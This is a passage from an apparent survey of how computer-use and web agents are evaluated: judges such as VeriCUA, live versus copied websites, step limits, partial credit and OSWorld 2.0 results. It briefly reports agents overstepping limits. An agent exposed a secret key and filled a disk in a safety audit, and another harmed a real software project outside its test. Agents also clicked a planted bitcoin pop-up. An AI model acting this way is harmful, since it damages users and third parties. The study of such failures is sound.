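Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA, from October 2026, likewise uses the computer when it can and a recording otherwise. After writing its rubric, it chooses what to inspect for each requirement and keeps track of what each piece of evidence can prove. A saved file can show that a requirement was met, but the agent's statement that it saved the file, or a screenshot taken before it clicked "Save", can only suggest where to look.

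When it can use the computer, VeriCUA accepts a requirement if one lasting record, such as a file or a database entry, confirms it. It rejects a requirement only if two separate checks contradict it. Sessions that these rules don't settle remain undecided. Sun and colleagues compared it with a simple judge that saw only the request and the final screenshot, and used the benchmarks' coded checks as the reference:

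| Tasks | Simple judge: accuracy | Simple judge: failures wrongly passed | VeriCUA: accuracy | VeriCUA: failures wrongly passed | VeriCUA: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 15.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 27.9% | 79.5% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 24.8% | 86.4% | 5.4% | 30% |

The accuracy figures count undecided sessions as failures. VeriCUA is clearly better than the simple judge at catching false successes. In one phone task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The simple judge passed the session, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage. The results for recognizing real successes were mixed. VeriCUA recognized more of them than the simple judge on the phone, slightly fewer on OSWorld and the same share on ScienceBoard.

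Access to stored data made the biggest difference to how many sessions VeriCUA could decide. On the phone tasks, it decided 45% of sessions when it could only look at the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly passed three of 41 failed sessions in both cases.

When VeriCUA has only a recording to judge from, it goes through it up to three times, each time looking first for support and then for contradictions. It still had to fall back on its quick first verdict for 23% of the WebArena sessions. Its advantage when judging from recordings alone is much smaller than the headline results suggest. On OSReward's full set, VeriCUA scored 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for OSReward's own simple judge, also running on Gemini 3 Flash, and its balanced accuracy was lower, at 86.3% against 88.2%.

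On the hard sessions, VeriCUA's accuracy was 13 points higher than that judge's, but its balanced accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%. Most of those sessions had failed, so a stricter judge gains accuracy on them even if it also rejects more of the successful ones. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per OSReward session, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. The evidence that a more active search is worth the extra tokens is therefore weak for recordings alone.

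*SeekJudge* (2026) also searches recordings, using one agent to find relevant evidence and another to analyze it. Its test set has human labels for every step and for the outcome, so researchers can check whether a judge found the actual mistake. About 500 of the roughly 5,000 steps are wrong, so a judge that approved every step would be about 90% accurate without finding any mistakes.

### What remains after a live web session

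VAGEN and VeriCUA both gain most clearly when the computer is still in the state the agent left it in. Researchers can save a virtual machine and restore it later, as Sun and colleagues did with their Android phone in about 15 seconds. Cui and colleagues found that restoring a desktop takes more resources, and repeating the agent's actions can lead to a different result. They instead ran several checks in a row on the same machine and told the judge not to change anything.

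Much of a live website's end state is stored on someone else's server. Restoring the virtual machine brings back the browser and any local files, but not yesterday's room prices or an expired shopping cart. The judge may also need the user's login to check whether an order exists. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that access beyond the recording helps only where researchers can instrument the environment.

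Checking a result without changing anything is also harder on the web. VeriCUA uses only a fixed list of read-only commands, which works for files and databases on a machine the researchers control. A judge that clicks through a website may change data by accident. For example, opening an email may mark it as read, and testing a booking form may put a room on hold.

The best time to check is just after the agent stops, before the harness closes the browser. In the surgeon task, a judge could then inspect the ten tabs directly. After the browser closes, the judge could still open the ten links, but it would have to rely on the recording to determine which pages the agent had left open.

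## Whether to test on live websites or on frozen copies

Live sites come closer to what users will experience, but copies make it easier to tell whether one agent is better than another. If the hospitals' websites ran on the researchers' own machines, a judge could inspect the agent's ten tabs on surgeons a week later and find everything as the agent left it. WebArena makes this possible because its sites are copies that researchers can reset, while Odysseys sends agents to the real web.

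### The case for live sites

On real websites, cookie banners cover buttons, pages load slowly and products sell out. Copies mostly leave out these problems, and they are also small. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) generate test websites automatically in *WebForge* and acknowledge that each has tens to hundreds of products, while a real shop can have millions. An agent can find the cheapest lamp on a site with 80 lamps by opening every page, which wouldn't work on a site with 80,000.

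A copy also stays the same from year to year, so developers can tune an agent to it. For example, the agent may learn where WebArena's shop keeps its order history, which raises its score without making it better at using other shops. On a live site, a redesign could make that knowledge useless.

This protection is only partial, because developers can train agents on live sites too. Online-Mind2Web uses real websites, but it did not stay hard for long. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025), the company's account of its own web agent, describes training on live sites and reports a score of 78.7% on the benchmark. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports 97.3% for a version released six months later, a figure that the benchmark's maintainers helped verify.

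### The case for copies

On a frozen copy of a website, an agent tested in June finds the same prices and available rooms as one tested in March. If their scores differ, the difference comes from the agents or chance, not from changes to the website. Researchers can also run each agent many times from the same starting point and use code to read the site's records.

Agents tested on live websites can also make real purchases and bookings. For example, each successful run of one WebForge task would reserve a wedding venue if the site were real. The user is planning a wedding for 80 guests and wants a date in May 2026 when the venue's price calendar is yellow or green and its white roses are in full bloom, preferably a Saturday. The agent has to compare the calendar with a chart of flowering times, which leaves May 15 to 19, and then book Saturday the 16th with premium catering. It must report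 a confirmation code from the site and the correct total of $11,440, which is made up of $3,200 for the venue, $7,200 for the food and a 10% fee.

### How live tests go wrong

Live tasks expire as websites change. Yuan and colleagues cite two estimates for Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks from 137 real websites. In one sample, 12% of the tasks had expired within a year. By the other estimate, nearly half had become outdated within two years, or close to 29% a year at a steady rate. The two studies may have counted different changes, but even at the lower rate, new scores soon stop being comparable with old ones.

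Websites also block agents. Dong and colleagues found 5 broken tasks among the 23 AssistantBench failures they audited. In one, an agent searching for a place to eat got an error on DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA on Google. The audit covered only failures, so broken tasks would make up a smaller share of all attempts.

Xu and colleagues began with 139 popular websites for CAP and dropped 31 (22%) because the sites blocked automated access or required a login. They argue that keeping these sites would have made it hard to tell an agent's mistakes from barriers it couldn't control. The resulting score is easier to interpret, but it leaves out sites that block agents and sites that an agent could use if its user had an account.

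Where and when a test runs can also matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *ClawBench*, a benchmark of everyday tasks on live sites, and warn that pages vary by region and account and that companies experiment by showing different layouts to different visitors. A test server in Germany might receive prices in euros and a privacy notice that a user in Boston would not see. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much such differences change a score.

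### How blocking adds up across sites

One blocked site can spoil a task that needs several. If an agent can reach each site with probability p, and blocks on different sites are independent, it can reach all n sites with probability

P = pⁿ

With five sites and a 95% chance of reaching each, this is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

| Chance of reaching each site | 1 site | 3 sites | 5 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
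| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

If a run counts as a failure whenever a site blocks the agent, even an agent that never made a mistake would complete only 77% of the five-site tasks. An agent that could complete 60% of them if no site blocked it would score about 46%.

Treating blocks on different sites as independent is a simplification. Websites often use the same bot-detection services, so a browser that is blocked on one site will probably be blocked on others. The blocks would then affect fewer tasks, and the agent would reach all five sites in more than 77% of tasks, but at most 95%. Agents can also work around some blocks, for example by choosing a surgeon from another hospital.

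### Benchmark answers that are already online

Testing on a copy that is cut off from the rest of the internet keeps an agent from looking up a benchmark's answers during the test. But as Dong and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop developers from training or tuning a model on published tasks beforehand. Their audit didn't measure how often agents look up answers or how often developers use the tasks this way.

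Benchmark designers often keep some tasks private as a precaution. Xu and colleagues hold back 228 of CAP's 420 tasks. Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026) hold back 400 of the 870 tasks in *WebDS*, a benchmark of data analysis on the web, and use changing selections of them for the official leaderboard. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, which audits have often found in public ones. The tasks also become less private with use, because anyone who tests a commercial agent has to send its developer the questions.

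### Writing the task on the day of the test

The simplest remedy for changing pages is to date each run and test all the agents within the same few days. But a new model's scores then can't be compared fairly with last year's unless someone reruns the older models. At the prices Zhang and colleagues report, one run of ClawBench costs about $1,150 in model fees for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $2,700 for all eight models they tested. Some older models may also no longer be available.

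Tasks that name a fixed date also expire, so Gou and colleagues reworded some of those in Mind2Web 2. A request for "next Wednesday" stays valid, but the judge has to know which date that means.

Navi-Bench, which Yutori built with Halluminate, automates this. Its first version has 100 tasks on five live sites, including OpenTable, Craigslist and Google Flights. At the start of each run, a program fills in current dates in both the request and the success criteria. As the agent browses, a short script reads the page and checks whether the agent has selected the right date, time and other details. A restaurant task stays valid even if the restaurant is fully booked, since the agent only has to select the right details.

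The scripts Yutori describes bring some of the reliability of a state check to live websites without needing access to their databases. According to Yutori's description, they check the agent's search but not its reply, so an agent that found the right page and misread it could still pass. Each site also needs its own script, which someone has to write and then repair after a redesign. Yutori considers this acceptable because each script has to work on only one site, whereas an agent has to work across the whole web.

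The second version adds sites such as Zillow and Redfin, and online shops where the scripts have privileged access to the cart. On this version, Yutori reports 88% for Navigator n1.5, 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 75% for GPT-5.5. Navigator's lead deserves some caution, because Yutori helped design the test and had trained the earlier Navigator with the same kind of check.

### What a replica can reproduce

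REAL, a benchmark of 112 tasks, uses replicas of well-known sites under invented names, such as Omnizon for Amazon and Udriver for Uber. The replicas store their data in the browser, where code can read it to check the agent's work. But *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) used REAL's model judge instead of its coded check because the judge was more accurate.

Newer replicas copy more of the original site. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) saves a real site's page structure, styling and logos, then rebuilds the site around a small local database. The database contains mainly real data from public sources such as ESPN, Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap. The site's usual address is redirected to the copy, so the agent can visit it as if it were the original.

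WebForge generates new websites instead of copying real ones. One AI agent plans a task, another builds a website for it, and a third adds pop-up ads, cookie notices and delays. A fourth carries out the planned solution in a browser, and Yuan and colleagues keep the task only if the solution works. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 76% of these and 58% of roughly the hardest third.

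Each WebForge site is a set of files that runs without a server, so anyone can open it years later. That also means it can't offer changing flight prices, two people editing one document, or an order affected by someone else's purchase. Yuan and colleagues argue that clean copies make agents look more robust than they are, but they don't report how the same agents perform without the pop-ups, so their results don't show how much the added realism matters.

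Yutori provides a more direct comparison between a live site and a copy. It wrote similar tasks for Google Flights and for Noodle Flights, Halluminate's simulated version, and ran four models on both:

| Model | Google Flights (live) | Noodle Flights (copy) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| Navigator n1 | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.8% | 66.3% |

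The models rank in the same order on the copy and the real site, and every model did slightly worse on the copy. Training on Noodle Flights also improved Navigator's results on Google Flights, although that stage of training never used the real site. These results are good evidence that a careful copy can stand in for Google Flights, but weak evidence about other websites, since they cover four models and roughly 20 tasks on one kind of site.

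Yutori's other results fit the worry about tuning. Navigator led the next-best model by 9 points across Navi-Bench's five live sites, but by 18 points across Halluminate's five simulated ones. Training on simulated sites may have improved its performance mainly on such sites. But the tasks also differed, which could also explain the wider lead, and Navigator came second on Noodle Flights, which Yutori did use for training.

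### Adding faults on purpose

Researchers can also make an existing test less tidy. WAREX is a program that sits between the agent and the website and changes what the agent receives. It can delay a page, replace it with an error message or insert a pop-up, without any change to the agent or the benchmark. Kara and colleagues used it with three older agents, all running on GPT-4o. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error:

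| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent often gave up, and its average session fell from about 13 steps to 3. A person would probably have reloaded the page. The instruction almost eliminated the problem on WebVoyager, partly reduced it on WebArena and had little effect on REAL. Newer models may not need the instruction.

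These drops measure how the agents react to a fault, not how often real websites have one. Kara and colleagues chose when the faults occurred, so subtracting the drop from a WebArena score doesn't predict success on the live web. Injected faults are more useful for comparing agents, because every agent can face the same error on the same page.

A copy also allows tests that would be irresponsible on a real site. Kara and colleagues added a pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated prank website. The GPT-4o agent clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, and the lowest count among the three models tested was 97. Some agents continued their task on the prank site, including one that searched there for a laptop.

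### Replayed routes and paired tests

A benchmark can also keep a record of how to solve each task. For GTA, Huang and colleagues crawl a website, save a text outline of each page and map the links between pages. The system stores each two-page question with a short route of clicks and scrolls to the answer. Replaying the route is an easy way to check that a task still works. When pages change, researchers can crawl the site again and generate new tasks for about 10 cents each.

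The low price has drawbacks. People who checked 100 of the answers confirmed only 87, so a perfect agent could lose around 13 points. That loss is too small to explain the low scores on tasks that span two sites, where an agent built on Browser Use scored 12.5% with Mayo Clinic and WebMD and 4.2% with Drugs.com and CVS Health. A new set of tasks may also be easier or harder than the last, which again makes it difficult to compare scores over time. The tasks involve no logins, forms or checkouts, so the stored routes show only how to find things.

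Hsu and colleagues offer two versions of WebDS, one that uses live websites and one that uses frozen copies of some of them. Suppose an agent scores 40% on both versions in January, but in June the same agent scores 30% on the live version and still 40% on the copies. The websites have probably become harder to use, since the agent hasn't changed. With only the live version, a developer might attribute the drop to the agent.

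So far, this is only a possibility, because all the published scores are for the live version. The best agent, Browser Use with GPT-5.1, completed 22% of the tasks, compared with about 90% for people. Scores for the same tasks on the copies would show how much of that gap comes from the live web. Running both versions means maintaining two tests, and the copies cover only a subset of the sites.

### Stopping the final submission

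Many useful tasks end with an order, an application or a reservation, and most live benchmarks avoid them. ClawBench has 153 such tasks on 144 live platforms and lets the agent do everything except the last step:

1. A person completes the task in the test browser and identifies the final request, which is the message from the browser to the website that would place the order or send the application.
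2. The researchers record the request's address pattern, its type and the fields it must contain.
3. During the test, software watches the browser's traffic while the agent searches, logs in and fills in forms on the real site.
4. When the agent triggers the final request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the website.
5. A model judge compares the saved request and the recorded session with the person's version.

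The saved request is strong evidence of what the agent did because it contains the name, date or product that the website would have received, even if the agent's summary differs. In runs by people, the software blocked the final request in all 153 tasks and never blocked ordinary browsing. But the website never processes the request, so evaluators can't tell whether it would have rejected an order because the item had just sold out.

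The method also limits what the benchmark can include. Zhang and colleagues leave out tasks that need an identity document or a code sent to a phone. They also exclude payments with no safe place to stop, and tasks with more than one irreversible step. For example, a flight and a matching hotel would need two bookings, and the agent might have to complete the first before it could make the second.

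Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1% and GPT-5.4 with 6.5%. 68 of the tasks weren't completed by any model. The failures had several causes. Some agents ran into bot defenses, which count as failures if they prevent the agent from completing the task. Others refused tasks, ran out of time or reached the final confirmation and didn't press the button. Stopping at the confirmation isn't always a fault, since Microsoft's verifier rewards stopping before a payment unless the user has given permission.

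The judge, which runs on Sonnet 4.6, adds some uncertainty. It agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's sessions and 85% of GPT-5.4's. Of GPT-5.4's 153 sessions, the judge passed 10, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they never passed the same session and agreed only on failures. Cohen's kappa for GPT-5.4 is about −0.08, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.85 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's success rate is low by either count, but the judge's verdicts can't be used to tell which tasks it completed.

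### Risks to people outside the test

ClawBench's software blocks only the request that the researchers expected. Zhang and colleagues say that browsing can still have side effects. If an agent can't submit a job application and writes to the employer through a contact form instead, the message may go through. The people who checked all 153 tasks followed the intended route, so their check doesn't show how often an agent would find another one.

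On live websites, even a task that seems harmless can inconvenience strangers. A test booking can keep a real customer from getting a table, and an invented inquiry about an apartment wastes a landlord's time. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent with internet access took harmful actions against a real software project outside the test. Site owners and users haven't agreed to take part in these experiments, which is a good reason to use frozen copies for any task that sends, posts or buys something.

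A single task can combine a live website with a frozen copy. In one WebDS task, the agent has to calculate an average from US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention data and post the result on "Reddit", which in this benchmark is WebArena's copy of a forum. The agent can therefore work with real health data without posting anything where real users would see it.

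## What a score means under step limits and partial credit

Jang and colleagues report three scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 200 Odysseys tasks. With a limit of 100 steps, it completed 44.5% of the tasks in full and met 68.9% of the requirements on the average task. With a limit of 200 steps, it completed 76.5%. The differences come from what they counted and how long the agent could work.

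### Results on Odysseys

In the main 100-step experiments, every model used its highest reasoning setting, if it had one. These are the results for six of the eight models, with the perfect rate also split by difficulty:

| Model | Partial score | Perfect rate | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% |
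| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 42.6% | 13.5% | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 22.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.0% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 completed 44 of the 45 easy tasks, which include the kitchen task, but only 12 of the 109 hard ones, which include the tour of 30 baseball stadiums. Over half of the tasks are hard, which pulls the overall score down. If the benchmark had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, the same success rate at each level would give Opus an overall score of 60%.

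### Failures that come together

Suppose every task had six requirements and Opus met each one 68.9% of the time, independently of the others. It would then complete 0.689⁶, or about 11%, of the tasks. Its actual completion rate was four times as high, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks.

Missed requirements tend to fall in the same tasks, partly because some tasks are harder than others, but the pattern also holds among the hard tasks alone. Opus had a partial score of 53.2% on the hard tasks and completed 11% of them perfectly, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the requirements were independent. The step limit is a likely cause, because an agent that runs out of steps misses all the requirements it had left until the end.

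The partial score includes finished tasks, so it can be high even when an agent achieved little on the rest. GPT-5.4's partial score is 13 points higher than Qwen-3.5-9B's, entirely because GPT-5.4 finished more tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, GPT-5.4 met an average of (55.4 − 33.5) / (100 − 33.5), or 33%, of the requirements, and Qwen met 34%.

### What chance could explain

Another illustrative calculation shows how much the choice of tasks matters. If the 200 tasks were a random sample of similar requests, the 95% margin of error for a success rate p on n tasks would be roughly

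1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Opus, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.445 × 0.555 / 200), or about 7 percentage points, so its success rate on such requests could be anywhere from 38% to 51%.

GPT-5.4 leads Sonnet 4.6 by only 2.5 points, or five tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Opus's 11-point lead over GPT-5.4 is probably real, because the margin of error for a difference between two such rates is about 9.5 points. That margin would be smaller if both models tended to fail the same tasks. These margins don't cover errors by the judge or changes to the websites between runs.

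### Twice as many steps

The 100-step limit stopped 39% of Opus's sessions. Its sessions with partial credit lasted 97 steps on average, so most of them must have reached the limit or come close. Jang and colleagues therefore ran Opus again with up to 200 steps:

| Steps allowed | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rate | 44.5% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 76.5% |

The extra steps raised the number of completed tasks from 89 to 153. (The paper's appendix gives the first number as 86, but 86 would be 43%, and the results by difficulty add up to 89.) Opus gained about 3 points for every ten extra steps between 100 and 150, although Jang and colleagues say on the benchmark's website that scores level off after about 80 steps.

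With 200 steps, 29 sessions still reached the new limit. Jang and colleagues calculate that the perfect rate would have been 86% if all of those had eventually succeeded. This is only 19 tasks more than Opus completed, which implies that in ten of the 29 sessions Opus had already met every requirement but hadn't stopped. Opus failed another 28 tasks for reasons other than the limit.

On the 76 hard tasks, raising the step limit from 100 to 200 increased the share Opus completed from about 10% to 64.5%. Qwen-3.5-9B completed one task in the first 100 steps and no more by step 200. The 200-step limit stopped only eight of Qwen's sessions, so Qwen would have completed at most nine tasks without a limit.

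A low step limit can hide most of the difference between two agents. On these tasks, Opus led Qwen by about 9 points at 100 steps and by 63 at 200. At 15 steps, all the models scored close to zero.

The right limit depends on how long a user would wait. Opus needs half an hour for 100 steps, which Jang and colleagues consider far longer than people would accept for these tasks, and 200 steps would take about an hour. Someone who leaves the agent running during a meeting may care more about the 76.5%, while someone watching the screen may care more about how much the agent finishes in ten minutes.

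### What more steps don't fix

In one 200-step session, the user wanted a plan for a birthday weekend in New York. Opus spent 140 steps comparing the Arlo hotels' rates for every weekend in May and filtering Yankees home games on Ticketmaster. It never opened the individual game pages to record prices and venues, and it never wrote the plan. Research without a finished product was the most common remaining failure at 200 steps, as it had been among the zero scores at 100. An agent that fails this way may spend extra steps on more research.

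Other sessions failed because Opus gave up a method that was working, as in the clinical trials task.

Both leading models, Opus and GPT-5.4, struggled with tasks that had many parallel items. They scored zero on every task that required visiting 10 to 30 places, and often got stuck in the first phase, such as collecting game schedules. In a 200-step session about academic jobs, Opus spent about 175 steps compiling details of Indiana University's graduate program and ran out of steps before it could compare programs.

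In the baseball tour, for example, the user wants 30 games, the cheaper way to travel each of the 29 legs between them, 30 hotels and 30 places to eat. The agent has to find 119 things before it writes the itinerary. Some pages list several of these, as a game schedule does, but an agent that looked up one item per step would reach a 100-step limit before it finished.

The rubric also makes it hard to earn partial credit on this task. One requirement is an itinerary with all 30 stadiums and an official game for each, and another is the cheaper way to travel between all the stops. An agent that planned 20 stadiums correctly would fail both. This probably explains some of the zeros. A rubric with one requirement per stadium would show how far each agent got.

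The number of items alone doesn't make a task impossible. GPT-5.4 found ten surgeons in 93 steps, but it needed only one profile page for each surgeon, while the stadium task requires a game, a travel leg, a hotel and a restaurant for each stadium. Jang and colleagues suggest that agents could divide such work among several subagents. Step counts would then be even harder to compare, because ten subagents with 100 steps each could make a thousand calls to the model.

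### Credit per step

To reward agents that work quickly, Jang and colleagues introduced a measure called trajectory efficiency. It divides each task's partial score, sᵢ, by the number of steps, nᵢ, and averages the result over all N tasks:

E = (1/N) Σ sᵢ / nᵢ

Trajectory efficiency is similar to a measure used in research on robots that navigate buildings, but that measure compares the robot's path with the shortest possible one. Nobody knows the smallest number of steps for an Odysseys task, so trajectory efficiency has no such reference.

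The formula can favor an agent that gives up early. For example, an agent that meets one of six requirements in 10 steps scores (1/6) / 10, or 1.7% per step. An agent that meets five of six in 80 steps scores 1.0% per step, though most users would prefer its work.

The published results show the same problem. The last column here is a different measure, calculated by dividing the average number of steps by the perfect rate:

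| Model | Average steps | Trajectory efficiency | Perfect rate | Steps spent per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 1.15% | 33.5% | 192 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41.7 | 1.12% | 10.5% | 397 |
| Opus 4.6 | 81.3 | 1.06% | 44.5% | 183 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 0.79% | 31.0% | 259 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 78.3 | 0.75% | 13.5% | 580 |

GPT-5.4-mini scores higher than Opus on trajectory efficiency, although it completed less than a quarter as many tasks. It falls well behind when measured by steps per completed task, because its short failures no longer earn much credit. However, this second measure gives no credit to an agent that finds nine good surgeons when the task asks for ten.

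The number of actions in a step also varies by model. GPT-5.4 often sends several actions in one step, so it looks faster than Opus by step count even though its average session had more actions (about 131, compared with 81). The 100-step limit allowed GPT-5.4 roughly 200 actions, twice as many as Opus.

Counting steps makes sense for estimating the user's wait, since the model responds once per step. But responses differ in length and price, so time and cost are better measures when researchers have them.

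### The same problems on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* shows how much step limits and partial credit matter on longer tasks. Its 108 tasks would take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours each and use 31 self-hosted websites along with ordinary desktop programs. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts in an email account, charges on a bank's website and personal details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email changes what it has to do.

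When the agent stops, the benchmark checks the end state against an average of 27 checkpoints. Code performs most of these checks, and a model judge accounts for 11.5% of the total score. A task counts as complete only if it passes every checkpoint.

The researchers ran some models in two ways, with one action per step and with several. All had a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Actions sent per step | Full completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Actions per task | Cost per task |
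|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | 150 | $26 |

Sending several actions at once nearly halved the number of steps Opus 4.8 took, but more than doubled the number of actions and hardly changed the cost. Someone who compared only the steps would wrongly conclude that the agent had done about half as much work.

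GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have almost the same partial score. Opus 4.7 with several actions per step completed about six more of the 108 tasks, but that difference could be due to chance. Both models completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that would take more than about two and three quarter hours.

The step limit also affects how models compare. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark, publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with results at three limits. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, with one action per step, completed 4.6%, 13% and 13.9% at the same limits. GPT-5.5 therefore completed almost three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, but slightly fewer at 500. However, GPT-5.5 could send several actions per step, so it had a larger action budget than Opus 4.7 at every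 limit.

The value of partial credit depends on the task. A patient with an incomplete list of nine suitable surgeons can start calling their offices, but an employee whose expense claim has the right receipts and the wrong account code may have the whole claim sent back. Partial scores help a developer see whether an agent is getting closer to completing a task, while full completion is a better guide for someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it.

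Checking only the end state can also deny credit for progress that the agent later undid. An agent that fills in a form correctly and then overwrites it fails the checkpoint. Step-by-step marking, as in OSWorld-Pro, can show where the work went wrong, but an agent can score high for progress and still leave the user with nothing usable.

Neither score includes the benchmark's separate safety audit. In one session, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site and exposed a secret access key stored in one of the files. In another, it had 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. The completion rate doesn't show either problem.

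### From 20.6% to 72.6%

In June 2026, the best published result on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6%, by Opus 4.8. In September, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reported 72.6%. These two scores alone don't show that agents went from completing a fifth of the tasks to nearly three quarters in three months.

But the 72.6% includes partial credit, so the June figure to compare it with is 54.8%. The 72.6% also comes from a later release of the benchmark, covers only the tasks that work without internet access, and is the highest score OpenAI got at any level of reasoning effort.

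The change to offline tasks may not affect scores much. On those tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.2% in a run by the benchmark's researchers. Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks published results, lists 70.6% from Anthropic's run, apparently on the full set. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published scores of 65.7% on the offline tasks and 62.6% from an earlier test. Other settings may also have differed, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the tasks.

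OpenAI didn't publish a full completion rate for GPT-6 Astra, but other agents' results suggest a rough range. Steel.dev lists the agent Simular Sai with a partial score of 73.0% and a full completion rate of 28.3%. On Snorkel's leaderboard, the corresponding figures are 73.1% and 33.3% for one run of Opus 5, and 69.6% and 39.3% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. If GPT-6 Astra is similar, it completes roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks. That would still be clear progress since June, but much less than the two headline numbers suggest.

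The announcement's most useful comparison is with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, while Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Times can be compared even when models send different numbers of actions at once, although simulated times may not match how long users wait.

### Newer results on OSWorld 2.0

By early December 2026, several companies had published higher scores. The table combines figures from Snorkel's leaderboard and Steel.dev's list, with the June result for comparison:

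| Agent | Who ran it | Tasks and conditions | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's researchers | June release, 500 steps, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Listed by Snorkel | 500 steps, several actions per step, highest effort | 44.3% or 31.4% | 77.7% or 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release with modified tasks and grading, 500 steps | 41.7% | 77.9% |
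| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only, best of any effort | Not published | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August release, offline tasks only, 500 steps, Google's harness, best of three runs | Not listed | 69.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August release, Meta's harness, highest effort | 32.0% | 66.9% |

Snorkel lists Opus 5 twice at each of five effort levels. At the highest level, the two completion rates differ by 13 points, and Snorkel doesn't explain why. Steel.dev identifies the 31.4% score as Snorkel's own run, so the other set of results may come from a different tester or release. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, which suggests that the runs left out some tasks or that the scores are averages of several runs.

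Reporting the best of several runs also raises a score. If an agent's true average is 67% and its score varies by a couple of points from run to run, the best of three runs will usually be above 67%. Anthropic's 70.6% for Opus 5 is an average of five runs, so Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon has an advantage in that comparison.

The choice of metric can change the ranking. Muse Spark 1.3 is second on Snorkel's leaderboard, which ranks by full completion, but one of the Opus 5 runs below it has a higher partial score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts full completion. Steel.dev ranks by partial score because that score separates the agents better.

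The harnesses also differ. The benchmark's researchers mostly had agents work through the screen, but GPT-5.5 still spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent both screen actions and direct shell commands. It uses Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the judge and the simulated user who answers the agent's questions, whereas the benchmark's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and simulated user. On average, the judge can affect only about a ninth of the score, but a simulated user who gives clearer answers could help the agent with the rest of the task.

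As of December 5, Snorkel's leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It did show that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 47.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 46.9% on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. OpenAI had reported 59.3% for the older GPT-6 Astra, but the test had changed since then, so the newer model is probably not worse. These scores are also weak evidence of browsing ability, because graphical software was the main tool in only about a third of the test's public tasks.

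### The newest browsing scores

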